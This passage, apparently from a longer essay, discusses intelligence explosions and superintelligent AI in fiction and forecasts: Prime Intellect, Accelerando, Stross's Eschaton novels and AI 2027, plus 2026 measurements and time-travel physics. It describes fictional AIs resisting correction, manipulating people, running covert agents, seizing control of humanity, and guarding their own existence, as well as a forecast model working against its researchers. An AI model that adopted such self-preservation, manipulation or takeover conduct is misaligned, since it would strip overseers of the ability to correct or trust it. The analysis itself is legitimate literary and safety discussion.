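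A chip company, ChipTec, offers him processors that exchange signals instantly, through a quantum loophole called the Correlation Effect. Lawrence fills a disused warehouse with ten million of them, each over ten thousand times faster than a human nerve cell. The resulting computer, Prime Intellect, spends its first month as a television celebrity. The army wants weapons, Lawrence refuses, and ChipTec decides to close the project within two months unless it produces something useful. The takeoff then runs as follows:

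1. Prime Intellect asks for ChipTec's test data on the Correlation Effect. In less than a minute it finds the mistake in decades of quantum theory, and with it a way to move matter at a distance using the chips that it already has.
2. It tries this out by lifting Lawrence's briefcase, and then by teleporting a furious general back to the office he came from.
3. It scans the neighbourhood out of curiosity and finds a hospital, where Caroline, a 106-year-old cancer patient, is dying of a morphine overdose. The First Law compels it to save her. It restarts her heart, takes three minutes to remove the morphine molecule by molecule, and then removes her tumours.
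4. It can't watch over her and study medicine at the same time. One of its programs, which looks for new associations between ideas, proposes that it use its control over matter to improve itself.
5. It takes some rejected silicon crystals from the back of the warehouse and copies its own circuits into them. The job takes fifteen minutes, plus five for testing, and yields a block a metre long that is nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine.
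6. It reads a medical encyclopaedia and learns that Caroline's remaining illness is old age, which will kill everybody else as well unless something stops it.

Prime Intellect expands because it needs more capacity to save a patient, not because it wants to become a god. Williams makes this more convincing than a machine that simply craves power. The rules that Lawrence relied on to keep the machine safe drive its growth.

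The loop is less like Good's than it seems, because Prime Intellect makes more of the hardware it already has rather than designing a better kind of mind. Williams writes that Lawrence would probably have done the same if ChipTec had given him another hundred million processors. This is closer to Good's 1962 suggestion that a selfish machine might improve itself by growing larger. The explosion comes from the story's physics, which removes one bottleneck after another. For example, the new block draws nearly a megawatt, enough to melt it in a fraction of a second, but the Correlation Effect supplies the power and carries off the heat.

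In *Technical Background*, Williams explains that he assumed the universe was a big computer so that he could carry the curve as far as possible. He didn't expect the real universe to allow so much. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, he argues that a clever machine may find methods that people have missed but cannot use methods that do not exist, so a real singularity would very likely level off well short of the one in his novel. He had written another story, "Passages in the Void", about machines of that kind. They are entirely friendly, but their knowledge and control are limited, and one mistake wipes out the human race.

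For a short time Lawrence could have ended it. He spends several minutes in a daze, then opens the program that lets him edit the machine's associations and adds rules. The machine accepts a ban on altering people without their permission and another on reading their minds to predict them. It rejects a third, against using any technology to change a person's surroundings without permission, because by then it is busy saving Caroline. Lawrence considers tripping the circuit breakers in the basement only after this. He thinks it still has a good chance of working, but he loves the machine too much to kill it, and he goes outside to smell the grass.

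The characters have the means to stop Prime Intellect until about half an hour after it needs stopping. ChipTec's president argues against cutting the power because the company might lose the technology. When two officials confront Lawrence on a park bench, new processor blocks are already filling the square. They order a nuclear strike, but Prime Intellect has replaced every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one.

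### What Prime Intellect does with people

Prime Intellect then makes everyone immortal, grants nearly every wish and rebuilds the universe as a simulation that it can run more efficiently. It also destroys distant alien life that might threaten people. Caroline regains her youth and health. According to the jacket copy of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, she can have anything she wants "except the sense that her life has meaning", and for sport she has herself killed in elaborate ways, knowing that the machine will always restore her.

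Williams blames the design of the Three Laws, which govern how the machine responds to each person's immediate needs and desires but include no larger purpose against which it could judge those desires. The machine also interprets the First Law so broadly that Lawrence can no longer order it to change. Williams regards this as Lawrence's real failure, since he might have been able to fix other faults. Vinge had expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine weaker than its rivals, but Lawrence's rules leave the machine all-powerful and prevent him from correcting it.

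Williams also thinks that people would be miserable even under a better machine. He had watched expert card counters win or lose tens of thousands of dollars an hour at blackjack while barely hiding their boredom. He believes happiness comes from tasks that change the person doing them, and that an immortal would eventually run out of these. The card counters are weak evidence for this because blackjack, as he admits, is simple enough to master completely, and nobody has yet finished mathematics or music. His argument is stronger when applied to the world he invented, where nothing anyone does can cause lasting harm.

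Caroline and Lawrence confront the machine, and it appears to break down. They find themselves on an empty Earth, apparently mortal, where another day of life is worth working for because they can't be sure of getting it. Williams later suggested that they might still wake up in the simulation. If so, the machine staged the breakdown for their benefit, having learned that people often don't ask for what they need.

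### An economy that outruns its owners

In *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), no single machine is responsible for the intelligence explosion, so there is no equivalent of Lawrence's circuit breakers. The book joins nine stories that Stross published in *Asimov's Science Fiction* between 2001 and 2004, inspired at first by his work as a programmer at a fast-growing company in the dot-com boom. It follows three generations of one family through parts titled "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflection" and "Singularity".

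The growth begins in business. Manfred Macx, who lives by giving away profitable ideas, has patented a method of using evolving programs to patent every possible variation on an invention. He must take in more than a megabyte of text a day to stay current. The successors of a broken-up Microsoft have automated their lawyers, and these companies create and trade subsidiaries so fast that the subsidiaries no longer exist by the time a tax demand arrives. An AI in Russia has taught itself English from children's television and telephones Manfred to ask for help defecting. It turns out to be a group of uploaded lobsters, whose nervous systems researchers have copied neuron by neuron.

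None of these inventions is superintelligent, but each makes the next cheaper or quicker to develop, and the law falls further behind. Manfred's efforts put the lobsters in charge of an automated factory in space that can copy itself using material from a comet. His daughter Amber founds a small state near Jupiter and sends a copy of herself to an alien communications relay at another star. By the time the copy comes home, machines have taken apart much of the inner solar system and turned it into computers.

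Stross times the process by the computing power of the whole solar system. The planets together have a mass of about 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, and the narrator sets a threshold of one million instructions per second per gram, beyond which extrapolation becomes meaningless. This measure is easy to calculate with, but computing power is not intelligence, and a solar system full of chips might run only trivial programs.

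Suppose machines start with one kilogram of computer and double it every year. They need about ninety-one doublings to convert all the planets, so even with steady exponential growth (p = 1) they finish in less than a century. Ten years before the end they have converted only a thousandth of the mass, so people who judge by the number of planets left will think they have plenty of time. *Accelerando* can therefore reach as extreme an outcome as Williams's novel without miraculous physics, although sustaining that doubling rate for ninety-one years is a large assumption too.

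In Stross's plot, as in Vinge's argument, competition keeps the intelligence explosion going. The minds that now occupy the inner system, which the remaining people call the Vile Offspring, trade under rules called Economics 2.0 that no merely human mind can follow. Amber's copy comes home and finds she is bankrupt. Most of humanity has died, and the Offspring bring many of the dead back in damaged form. The survivors live in floating cities on Saturn, where Amber stands for election on a plan to flee and loses to a party that prefers to stay. The only control people still have over the process is this choice of where to live.

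The explosion eventually stops. The same thing has happened around other stars, and the resulting swarms of computers, known as Matrioshka brains, stay in their own systems because no link between stars can carry enough data for them. The travellers visit one whose builders have disappeared, leaving behind self-aware companies and scavengers that use visitors as currency.

The lobsters offer some of the refugees passage on their ships in return for exploring. In the last story, centuries later, the family has settled around the brown dwarf that the alien relay orbits. Aineko, once Manfred's robot cat, arrives and asks Manfred for something, promising to leave the family alone for good if he agrees. Stross has since explained that Aineko is a superintelligence and the book's narrator, and that it found people easier to manipulate when they thought they were dealing with a furry toy. The book's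 cheerful narrator is therefore one of the minds the family was escaping, and it may have been partly responsible for their long escape.

### The same story as a forecast

*AI 2027*, a forecast that reads like a thriller, is the best-known recent account of an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It follows an invented company called OpenBrain month by month, as each model the company builds speeds up the research that leads to the next. The first speeds up progress on algorithms by about 50%, and a later one makes a year's progress every week. The company's researchers find evidence that this later model is working against them, and a small committee votes on whether to continue. The story has a separate ending for each result.

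This scenario combines Williams's single machine with Stross's competition, since the committee members know that a Chinese rival is close behind. It also gives a figure for the strength of the feedback at each step, which the novels never do, so readers can compare those figures with what actually happens.

### The loop as researchers measured it in 2026

The loop that exists in 2026 looks more like Stross's than Williams's, because it runs through many companies, budgets and chip orders. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's own figures: its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code, and each person's code output has grown eightfold. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) posted shows that the median researcher there spent almost nothing a day on coding agents in February and about $600 a day in late August. These figures show heavy use but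 don't measure whether research is faster. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. By their rough numbers, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times faster, which is 9% a point. Even that is probably too high, since people tend to overrate such gains, so present loops are too weak to sustain themselves. They do seem to be strengthening, though, and an average over 16 points would hide a recent jump. Progress may also stall for lack of chips or data, or accelerate in coding and mathematics while other abilities lag, which happens in none of the four stories. In a note for METR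 (2026), a research organization that measures AI abilities, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

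## The Eschaton: an AI that forbids people to undo its own origin

A gatekeeper AI can forbid three different things:

- a first singularity, so that nobody ever builds a superhuman mind;
- a rival, so that nobody builds another superhuman mind once one exists;
- the undoing of its own origin, so that nobody reaches into the past and prevents the singularity that produced it.

A laboratory that builds ever more intelligent machines would break a ban on first singularities or on rival AIs, even if it had no interest in the past. A navy that used today's computers to build a time machine would break only a ban on undoing the AI's origin. An AI might forbid a first singularity for humanity's sake, but the other two bans mainly protect the AI.

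An AI's ban on undoing its own origin is central to two novels by Charles Stross, *Singularity Sky* (2003) and *Iron Sunrise* (2004). The AI calls itself the Eschaton, a theological term for the end of the world. Stross's *Accelerando* has a separate setting, where no single mind is in charge and nobody could enforce a rule on everyone else. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018) mistakenly presents it as the story of how the Eschaton arose.

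### The removal and the commandment

In the novels, computers on Earth overtake human intelligence during the twenty-first century, with the help of a method for sending information into their own past. According to Strange Horizons, this happens so fast that people learn of it only when the new mind announces itself. It does so by making about nine billion people vanish in a moment, nine-tenths of a population that has just passed ten billion.

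The Eschaton leaves a message on computer networks and monuments. It tells people that it is not their god, that it is descended from them, and that it exists in their future. It gives them only one rule: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone. Or else."

Governments and economies collapse on Earth. The survivors have cornucopia machines, which can assemble almost any object from atoms, and they eventually find they can manage without states. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a real body that sets technical standards, takes over what remains of the United Nations. A century later the first faster-than-light ships leave Earth, and one of them finds some of the missing people living at Barnard's Star. Without asking anyone's permission, the Eschaton had moved them there through wormholes, shortcuts through space and time, and had scattered the rest over thousands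 of light years. It gave the colonies cornucopia machines, put up the same commandment on each world, and then mostly left them alone.

### One year back for every light year

The colonists also travelled back in time, by one year for each light year (the distance light travels in a year) between Earth and their new home. The reason for this rate depends on the idea of a light cone.

The light cone of an event contains everything the event could affect, and everything that could have affected it, without a signal travelling faster than light. If a star 100 light years away exploded fifty years ago, nobody on Earth could see the explosion or be affected by it for another fifty years. The explosion is outside the light cone of the present moment on Earth, although it has already happened.

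Suppose that colonists leave Earth in year T for a world d light years away, and so arrive in year T − d. A radio message they send home after s years there takes d years to arrive, so it reaches Earth in year T − d + s + d, which is T + s. A message sent on the day of landing therefore arrives in year T, just as the colonists leave, and no message at light speed can arrive earlier. But a ship that leaves after s years and makes the trip instantly reaches Earth in year T − d + s, which is before the colonists left whenever s is less than d.

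If the colonists leave in 2100, a date chosen to keep the sums simple, the results are as follows.

| Distance in light years | Colonists land | Radio message from the day of landing reaches Earth | Instant ship launched fifty years after landing reaches Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2094 | 2100 | 2144 |
| 100 | 2000 | 2100 | 2050 |
| 1,000 | 1100 | 2100 | 1150 |

The colonists land before they leave, so in a loose sense the Eschaton violates causality every time it settles a world. But the landing falls exactly on the edge of the departure's light cone, so no news of it can reach Earth in time to change anything. Only a faster-than-light return could reach Earth before the departure and create a causal loop. By settling these worlds, the Eschaton placed billions of people in its own past and created the danger that its commandment guards against. Anyone on a world 100 light years away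 who invents a fast enough ship within a century of landing could visit Earth before the singularity and try to prevent it.

The rule also gives the colonies very different ages. If the first ships from Earth arrive almost at once, a century after the removal, the colony at Barnard's Star is 106 years old and a colony 3,000 light years away is 3,100 years old. In its description of *Singularity Sky*, Penguin Random House describes the colonies as scattered over three thousand years and a thousand parsecs (about 3,260 light years), which roughly matches the rule.

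Faster-than-light ships would threaten the Eschaton even without this head start. In relativity, observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. Suppose a ship jumps instantly to a star 100 light years away, speeds up to half the speed of light away from Earth, and then jumps instantly back. At that speed, the moment on Earth that the crew counts as the present is 50 years earlier, so they get home 50 years before they left. Physicists call a path that returns to its own starting moment a closed timelike curve. In Stross's novels, any navy with good enough engines can attempt one.

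### A sabotaged fleet

According to Fourmilab, the Eschaton's punishments range from hitting a planet with objects moving at close to the speed of light to exploding a star and sterilizing a neighbourhood of worlds. Fourmilab says the Eschaton is protecting itself, since a time traveller could go back to before it emerged and stop the singularity. An exploding star also kills the offender's neighbours, so they have good reason to watch one another. Rachel Mansour, one of the two main characters, is an agent for a United Nations disarmament committee. Part of her job is to make sure nobody who buys technology from Earth uses it to provoke the Eschaton.

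*Singularity Sky* begins when telephones fall from the sky over Rochard's World, a poor colony of the New Republic. They come from the Festival, a travelling civilization of uploads, which will give people anything they want in return for a story or idea it hasn't heard. An exiled revolutionary, Burya Rubenstein, trades a political tract for a cornucopia machine, and within days the colony's economy and government collapse. The New Republic takes this for an invasion and sends a battle fleet from its capital, forty light years away.

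The fleet's commanders plan to gain surprise by jumping about four thousand years into the future, then travelling back in time to reach Rochard's World earlier than a direct voyage would allow. Rachel fears that the Eschaton will respond with an attack that forces many settled worlds to evacuate. She recruits Martin Springfield, an engineer from Earth who is upgrading the fleet's drives, to watch for signs of the plan. She doesn't know that Martin has worked for the Eschaton for ten years, through a contact who calls himself Herman, and has orders to make the plan fail slightly.

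Martin introduces an error of sixteen microseconds into the drive software, so the fleet arrives a little too late after its long detour. The Festival's automated defenders then destroy the fleet with self-replicating machines that eat the ships, and the Eschaton never has to punish anyone.

The Eschaton can blow up stars, but sabotage by a freelance engineer has advantages over punishment. It kills fewer people and hides the fact that the plan could have worked. If the Eschaton had destroyed the New Republic's worlds, every other navy would have learned that time travel was a real weapon. Officers whose attempt goes wrong may conclude that it isn't worth trying again.

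Reviewers disagree about whether the plan broke the commandment. HILOBROW's *Diamond Age 75 (72)* treats the destruction of the New Republic as certain if the plan had gone ahead, while Fourmilab places the voyage at the edge of the ban. The words "historic light cone" are ambiguous. On a narrow reading, they cover only events that could have influenced the Eschaton's birth, and a fleet that goes back a short way in time, to a point long after the singularity, would not affect those events. On a broad reading, the Eschaton's history includes the future in which it claims to exist, so any time loop might interfere with it.

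The plot fits the broad reading better, because the Eschaton intervenes in a trip that posed no threat to its birth. It may also care less about where a fleet goes than about whether anyone has a working method of time travel, since a navy that has learned to go back a month could later try to go back a century.

### The ban that failed

The New Republic has its own ban, which holds most technology at roughly the level of the late nineteenth century. Many of its founders came from eastern Europe and remembered the economic upheaval that followed the fall of communism. After a civil war, the winners destroyed their only cornucopia machine and imposed the ban so that everyone would have a settled place in society. The rulers kept starships for themselves.

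This human ban collapses within days of the Festival's arrival, when telephones fall from the sky, much as Vinge argued that no government could keep people from a technology that offered them an advantage. The Eschaton's ban also denies people an advantage, in this case a military one, and the New Republic's navy is willing to risk breaking it. The Eschaton's ban holds in *Singularity Sky* because the Eschaton is stronger than every navy and has an agent on board the flagship.

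Stross presents the collapse as only partly a liberation. Some people on Rochard's World become posthuman, and others die. After the Festival leaves, those who miss the old order gather in one city under the fleet's surviving officers, and Martin and Rachel open a shop in another. In *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, a discussion that Lebkowsky (2003) introduced on the online forum The WELL, Stross said that the gifts had not fundamentally changed people there. Most drifted back to what they knew because the new machines were unreliable and could kill anyone who didn't understand them.

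### A star that the Eschaton did not save

In *Iron Sunrise*, somebody succeeds in breaking the commandment. The star of a prosperous world called Moscow explodes with about a hundredth of the energy of a supernova, killing everyone on the planet at once and destroying the planet within an hour. Stars of that type do not explode by themselves. The reviewer at Kara.Reviews noted the worrying fact that somebody used a weapon that violates causality and the Eschaton didn't stop it.

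Moscow had its own deterrent, a fleet of slower-than-light warships, nearly impossible to detect, that would avenge any attack on the planet. The fleet is now on its way to New Dresden, a world of eight hundred million people that had quarrelled with Moscow over trade, and will arrive in thirty-five years. Two of Moscow's surviving ambassadors can recall it by sending codes, while three acting together can send a different code that makes the attack irrevocable. Somebody is killing the ambassadors, and if only one remains, nobody can recall the fleet.

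Both threats rely on retaliation so terrible that nobody will risk it. Moscow's failed to protect it and now endangers people who probably had nothing to do with the crime. The Eschaton could make the same mistake if it misjudged who had built a weapon, and its punishments reach further. Stross makes this danger easier to see with a human fleet, because readers can follow the fleet's rules and count the ambassadors.

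The Eschaton also works through people here. Unlike Martin, an adult who was paid for his work, Wednesday is a girl who has had an invisible friend called Herman since childhood. He speaks to her through her implants, helps her and occasionally asks for favours. She runs an errand for him on a space station just before the blast from Moscow's star arrives. Later, attackers connected with that errand murder her family. Wednesday uses the training Herman gave her but wonders, with good reason, whether he has her interests at heart.

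The villains are the ReMastered, a totalitarian movement that hopes to create a god greater than the Eschaton. Fourmilab compares their belief to the Omega Point of the physicist Frank Tipler, who imagined a mind at the end of the universe with unlimited computation and the ability to bring back the dead. The ReMastered extract the contents of people's brains and hijack the liner carrying Wednesday, Rachel and Martin.

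### Which ban the Eschaton enforces

The commandment forbids only causality violation, and in *Singularity Sky* the Eschaton seems to enforce nothing more. It gave its colonists cornucopia machines, which suggests it did not want to hold technology back. It also let the Festival put Rochard's World through a small singularity. Martin lists immortality, bioengineering and "weakly superhuman" AI among the things that people there received. A ban on first singularities or a strict ban on superhuman minds would have ruled this out. A Goodreads reviewer wrote that the Eschaton ignores human affairs unless somebody meddles with time travel.

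It is less clear whether the Eschaton would tolerate an equal. DD-B's *Book Note* (2005) finds no other transcendent AI in the setting, but Smorgasbook's *Iron Sunrise by Charles Stross* (2017) finds strong hints that a larger power, perhaps a match for the Eschaton, is directing the villains. It also takes "Eschaton" to be the name that a number of emerging AIs gave themselves, which would mean the Eschaton began as several minds that managed to cooperate, though the other accounts treat it as a single mind.

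The Eschaton's fight with the ReMastered does not show whether the Eschaton forbids rival minds or only causality violation. The ReMastered want to build a rival, but they are also tied to a weapon that violates causality, so the Eschaton would have reason to oppose them under either ban. In practice, the two bans may have much the same effect on the most powerful minds. The Eschaton owes much of its power to sending information into the past. A rival that used this method would violate causality simply by thinking, and one that gave it up would probably be weaker. The Eschaton's ban on undoing its origin therefore leaves room for other superhuman minds, as long as they do without this method.

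If the Eschaton does not forbid further singularities, something else has to explain why most of humanity hasn't had one. DD-B pointed out that people in *Iron Sunrise* have backups of themselves, cloned bodies and implanted memories, yet their society has changed much less than one would expect. The New Republic at least has censors and secret police to hold its people back, but other worlds have good computers and machines that can make anything, and they still run shipping lines and embassies. A ban on rivals would have explained this better than the rule Stross chose.

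### Why Stross invented the Eschaton and gave it up

Stross told Lebkowsky's forum in November 2003 that he had set out to write a space opera that mocked conventional ones by basing its naval campaign on a real disaster. In 1904 and 1905 the Russian Baltic Fleet sailed 18,000 miles around Africa and Asia to fight Japan, and lost most of its ships at Tsushima. Stross also wanted to criticize a type of conservatism whose adherents consider most people worth little and fit only to be led. None of this required a superintelligence, and an early draft did not contain the Festival. His editor suggested adding "singularity" to the title late on, because it was a buzzword.

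Stross needed the Eschaton for two other reasons. One was to perform what he called a "tap-dance around the yawning abyss of the Vingean singularity", since the singularity stood in the way of any writer of space opera. Because the Eschaton has scattered people across the stars, he has a galaxy full of human societies without centuries of expansion, during which somebody would surely have built a superhuman mind. In the novels that mind already exists, and after scattering people it lost interest in nearly everything they do. Vinge had protected his human characters in *A Fire Upon the Deep* by changing the laws of physics, and Stross protects his by giving the superhuman mind narrow concerns.

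The other reason was to reconcile faster-than-light travel with causality. An author who includes such travel and takes relativity seriously must explain why nobody uses it to change the past. Some authors assume a law of nature that prevents this. In Stross's novels, changing the past is physically possible but the Eschaton usually forbids it, so he can build a plot around characters who are tempted to try it despite the danger.

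When another member of the forum asked how much he believed in the futures he wrote about, he answered that *Singularity Sky* was "not very" plausible. It depended on faster-than-light travel and a "very strongly anthropic force", meaning a power that keeps the universe in a state where people can exist. He considered *Accelerando* more rigorous because it started much closer to the present.

*Iron Sunrise* was the last book in the series. Stross wrote in 2010 that his mistakes in it had left the setting "broken", and that he would not return to that setting. TV Tropes places the mistakes at the end of the book. *Charles Stross's Eschaton novels* (2013) recommends Stross's later essay on how he painted himself into a corner in *Iron Sunrise*. DD-B had complained in 2005 that the book never resolved the threat to the Eschaton.

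The corner may be the problem the same Goodreads reviewer raised by asking what weapon could hurt a being that talks to its own past and future selves. Such a being should be warned of any attack that will succeed, so only an enemy with similar powers could threaten it. But if both sides can alter the past, either might erase events that readers have already read about, and a third novel would have had to explain why they don't. The third novel Stross had been considering, whose plot he published in 2010 after giving up on the setting, was about other things. In *Space Pirates of KPMG*, named after the accounting firm, the New Republic's unpaid sailors turn to violent piracy and annoy the established pirates, who prefer to audit a ship's cargo and make their money on the commodities market.

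## Future machines that protect or change the past

The Eschaton bans time travel because a traveller might prevent the singularity that produced it. Any sufficiently powerful machine could reason in the same way. The argument has four premises:

1. The machine exists only because certain events happened in its past.
2. Somebody could go back and change those events.
3. The machine wants to go on existing.
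4. It can find and stop anybody who tries.

If all four are true, the machine has good reason to guard its own history. Poul Anderson used much the same argument half a century before Stross. In his story "Time Patrol" (1955), the Danellians, who evolved from humans over more than a million years, set up a police force to protect the history that leads to them. In "Delenda Est", published later that year, criminals change the outcome of a war between Rome and Carthage. The patrolmen restore the old history, which wipes out everyone living in the new one.

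The second premise is the most doubtful, because the guard is necessary only in stories where somebody can overwrite history. It is unnecessary if the story has a single fixed history or one that branches.

### One history that nobody can change

General relativity does not obviously rule out travel into the past. Kurt Gödel found in 1949 that a ship in a rotating universe could return to the time and place of its launch. In *Time Travel and Computing*, the roboticist Moravec (1991) reviewed later designs, including one that Kip Thorne's group at Caltech proposed in 1988. Engineers would hold a wormhole open and take one mouth on a round trip at close to the speed of light, so that it aged less than the other. A message could then leave one mouth before anyone sent it into the other. Moravec thought this might take a planet's worth of aluminium, spread into plates the area of Earth's orbit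 and an atom's width apart.

Hawking (1992) calculated that the energy of empty space seems to resist the formation of closed timelike curves, the paths that would allow travel into the past. If these curves can never form, the machine does not need to protect the past from time travel.

If closed timelike curves can form, physicists need a rule for what happens on them. In *Cauchy problem in spacetimes with closed timelike curves* (1990), Thorne, Igor Novikov and their colleagues proposed the principle of self-consistency, which allows an event only if it fits into a consistent history of the whole universe. Under this principle, there is one history, and it already includes whatever time travellers did. The philosopher David Lewis had defended a similar idea in 1976. According to Dunlap, in *Shakespeare's Free Lunch*, Lewis drew it from science fiction and believed that the genre's better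 writers and readers already knew it.

Novikov's example is a billiard ball that rolls into a time machine, comes out earlier and heads for its younger self on a course that would knock it away from the entrance. This seems contradictory, because if the younger ball never went in, the older one could not have come out to hit it. In a consistent version, the older ball arrives slightly off course and only grazes the younger one, which sends the younger ball in at exactly the angle that brings it out slightly off course.

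An assassin who tries to prevent the machine from being built is in the same position as the ball. Since the machine exists, the assassin failed. Moravec expected some odd accident to thwart every such attempt, perhaps a breakdown of the time machine. A guard might stop the assassin, but without the guard something else would have.

Even in a fixed history, the machine might still care what stops the assassin, because a war that destroyed the assassin's entire civilization would keep history as consistent as a jammed engine would. The machine could therefore have reason to discourage time travel, but its existence would not depend on doing so.

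In *Quantum mechanics near closed timelike lines*, the Oxford physicist Deutsch (1991) showed that requiring a single consistent history can restrict people in strange ways. Suppose a bit, which is either 0 or 1, meets an older version of itself. It flips if the older bit is 1 and otherwise stays the same. Then it goes back in time and becomes the older bit. If it starts as 0, it can meet a 0, stay 0 and go back as 0. If it starts as 1, there is no consistent outcome, because meeting a 0 leaves it as 1 and meeting a 1 turns it into 0. So nobody could have set the bit to 1, even years earlier and without knowing about the time machine.

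Deutsch later objected to this, citing what he called the principle of autonomy. Under this principle, people should be able to arrange the matter around them in any way the local laws of physics allow, whatever the rest of the universe is doing.

### Histories that branch

Deutsch avoided the restriction by using quantum mechanics, which allows the bit to be in a mixture of 0 and 1. He required that whatever mixture enters the time loop also come out of it. Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, explain this with the traditional example of a person who goes back in time to kill their grandfather. Let p be the chance that this person is born. The killer arrives only if the person is born, and the person is born only if no killer arrives. So p = 1 − p, which makes p one half.

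Deutsch interprets this as parallel worlds. In half of them the killer grows up and leaves, and in the other half the killer arrives from another world and the grandfather dies young. The killer's home world continues without the killer, and nobody who lived there disappears.

A machine in a branching history is therefore safe from assassins who leave from its own world, because they can only change another world. It may still care how many worlds have a machine like it. Suppose that the machine arises wherever no assassin arrives, and that assassins leave from a fraction q of the worlds where it has arisen. Deutsch's condition then gives p = 1 − qp, or p = 1/(1 + q), where p is now the fraction of worlds with the machine. If an assassin leaves from every such world, half of all worlds have the machine. If guards reduce the fraction q to one in ten, about 91% of all worlds have it. The guards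 in each world protect similar machines in other worlds, but don't affect the safety of the machine that employs them.

### A history that somebody can overwrite

In many time-travel stories, changing the past erases the future the traveller came from. This version of time travel is harder to state clearly than the others because it needs a second kind of time, in which one history replaces another. But it is the only version in which the argument for a guard fully works. The guard also has to succeed every time. A guard with a 99% chance of stopping each attempt has only about a 37% chance of stopping a hundred in a row.

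Moravec considered a case in which a message to the past changes everything that happens after it arrives, including the sending of the message. The altered message then changes history again, and this repeats until history stops changing. The simplest stable history is one in which nobody sends a message. Moravec called this Niven's law, after the science-fiction writer Larry Niven.

Attacks on the past tend to undo themselves, because if an assassin prevents the machine from being built, nobody later has a reason to send the assassin. A guard who stops an assassin preserves the history that produced the guard. The histories that last would therefore include some with no time travel and others with an effective guard. A mind like the Eschaton might remain once history stopped changing, even if nobody had planned it.

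The danger also depends on how far back people can travel. A wormhole of Thorne's type cannot take anyone to a time before it became a time machine, and Moravec's imaginary time-travelling computers have the same limit. If all time machines worked this way, a guard would need to deal only with those older than itself. Most novelists ignore this limit because it would rule out the most interesting destinations.

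### Why a time machine is also a powerful computer

Even if nobody can change the past, a rival's time machine would be dangerous because of what it could calculate. Moravec imagined a small component called a negative time delay, which outputs a signal a fixed time before receiving it. If engineers use this component to send an ordinary computer's output back as its own earlier input, the computer can run only on an input that it returns unchanged. They can therefore design the computer to return an input unchanged only when that input is the answer to a problem.

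Suppose somebody wants to factor 91 and builds a box that accepts a whole number from 2 to 90. If the number divides 91 exactly, the box returns it unchanged. Otherwise, the box returns the next number, going from 90 back to 2. The range excludes 1 and 91 because they also divide 91 but aren't useful answers. The negative delay then delivers the output to the box's entrance early enough to be the number the box received.

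| Number received | Divides 91? | Number returned | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 3 | No |
| 6 | No | 7 | No |
| 7 | Yes (7 × 13) | 7 | Yes |
| 8 | No | 9 | No |
| 13 | Yes (13 × 7) | 13 | Yes |
| 90 | No | 2 | No |

A number that does not divide 91 cannot be on the loop, because the box would return a different number from the one it received, and the two must be the same. Only 7 and 13 are consistent, so one of them appears as soon as the box is switched on. An ordinary computer that used the same box repeatedly, starting from 14, would need 82 steps to reach 7, while the time loop needs only one division. For a 600-digit number whose only factors are two huge primes, trying candidates one by one would take far longer than the age of the universe, but the time loop would still need only one division.

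The rule leaves open whether 7 or 13 appears. Deutsch suggested that nature chooses the most disordered of the consistent mixtures, which would make each appear half the time. If the machine is asked to factor 97, which is prime, no number from 2 to 96 is consistent. Moravec expected a machine in this position to fail to start, or to hover in an undecided state. Under Deutsch's condition, all 95 candidates are equally likely, and a single division shows that the one that appears is not a factor.

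Aaronson and Watrous used cycles like this one to work out exactly how much a time loop adds to a computer. They considered calculations that need a modest amount of memory but an enormous number of steps, such as deciding whether White can force a win within a set number of moves on a large Go board. Their box receives a snapshot of the calculation, together with a proposed answer of yes or no, and works as follows:

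1. If the calculation is unfinished, the box advances it by one step and leaves the proposed answer alone.
2. If the calculation has finished, the box replaces the proposed answer with the true result and returns to the first snapshot.

The box corrects any wrong answer at the end of the cycle. Under Deutsch's condition, the only consistent mixture contains every snapshot of the calculation in equal parts, each with the correct answer attached. The user can read the answer from any snapshot, although the box has done only one step of the calculation.

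Aaronson and Watrous proved that a computer with a time loop can quickly solve exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. An ordinary computer could also solve these problems, given enough time, using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A quantum computer with a time loop can quickly solve the same problems and no others. Aaronson and Watrous also rejected the simpler idea that somebody could run a calculation for 10^1000 years and send the answer back, because the work done inside the loop should be counted too.

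Moravec had tried to solve chess with a chain of time loops, but his design depended on calculations running in parallel worlds that nobody observed, and he was not sure it would work. Aaronson and Watrous's method does not need these calculations, though it does depend on Deutsch's condition. Deutsch also found that noise would swamp the answer unless the chance of an error was below about 1 in 2^n for an answer of n bits. For a hundred bits, that is less than one in 10^30. Aaronson and Watrous replied that standard error correction could make their own calculation reliable enough.

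Moravec pointed out that a time loop could find the best arrangement of logic gates and the fastest program for a task. A computer with a time loop could therefore help its owners design better computers. Good's argument lacked a reason why gains would continue. Time loops would supply one, at least until the designers reached the limits that Aaronson and Watrous found. Moravec published his essay in 1992 in *Extropy*, a magazine of the movement whose mailing list later debated Vinge's ideas.

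A guardian machine has a reason to ban time machines whether history can be overwritten, is fixed, or branches. In the first case, the ban protects the machine's existence. In the other two, it stops a rival from building a computer that could outthink the guardian.

### Answers that nobody worked out

Deutsch hoped that such computers were physically impossible, because they produce knowledge that nobody has worked out. In his example, a time traveller shows a mathematician the proof of a theorem. The mathematician publishes it, and the traveller learns it from the publication before travelling back. Deutsch holds that solutions to problems come only from evolution or rational thought, so he looked for ways quantum mechanics might rule out such cases.

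Dunlap replies that a proof without an author is odd but not contradictory. A man who prevents his own birth both exists and does not exist, whereas the events in the story of the proof are consistent with one another. Dunlap adds that Deutsch's parallel worlds don't remove the problem, since some of them would look to their inhabitants exactly like a world where a proof had come from nowhere. He seems right that logic alone does not exclude these cases. Deutsch's principle describes what scientists accept as an explanation, and it may not hold in nature.

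Novelists and film-makers had been using such loops for decades, often to explain where a time-travelling agency or machine came from. An agency that owes its existence to a loop has to protect the loop from its enemies and carry out its own part in it.

### Four stories about changing the past

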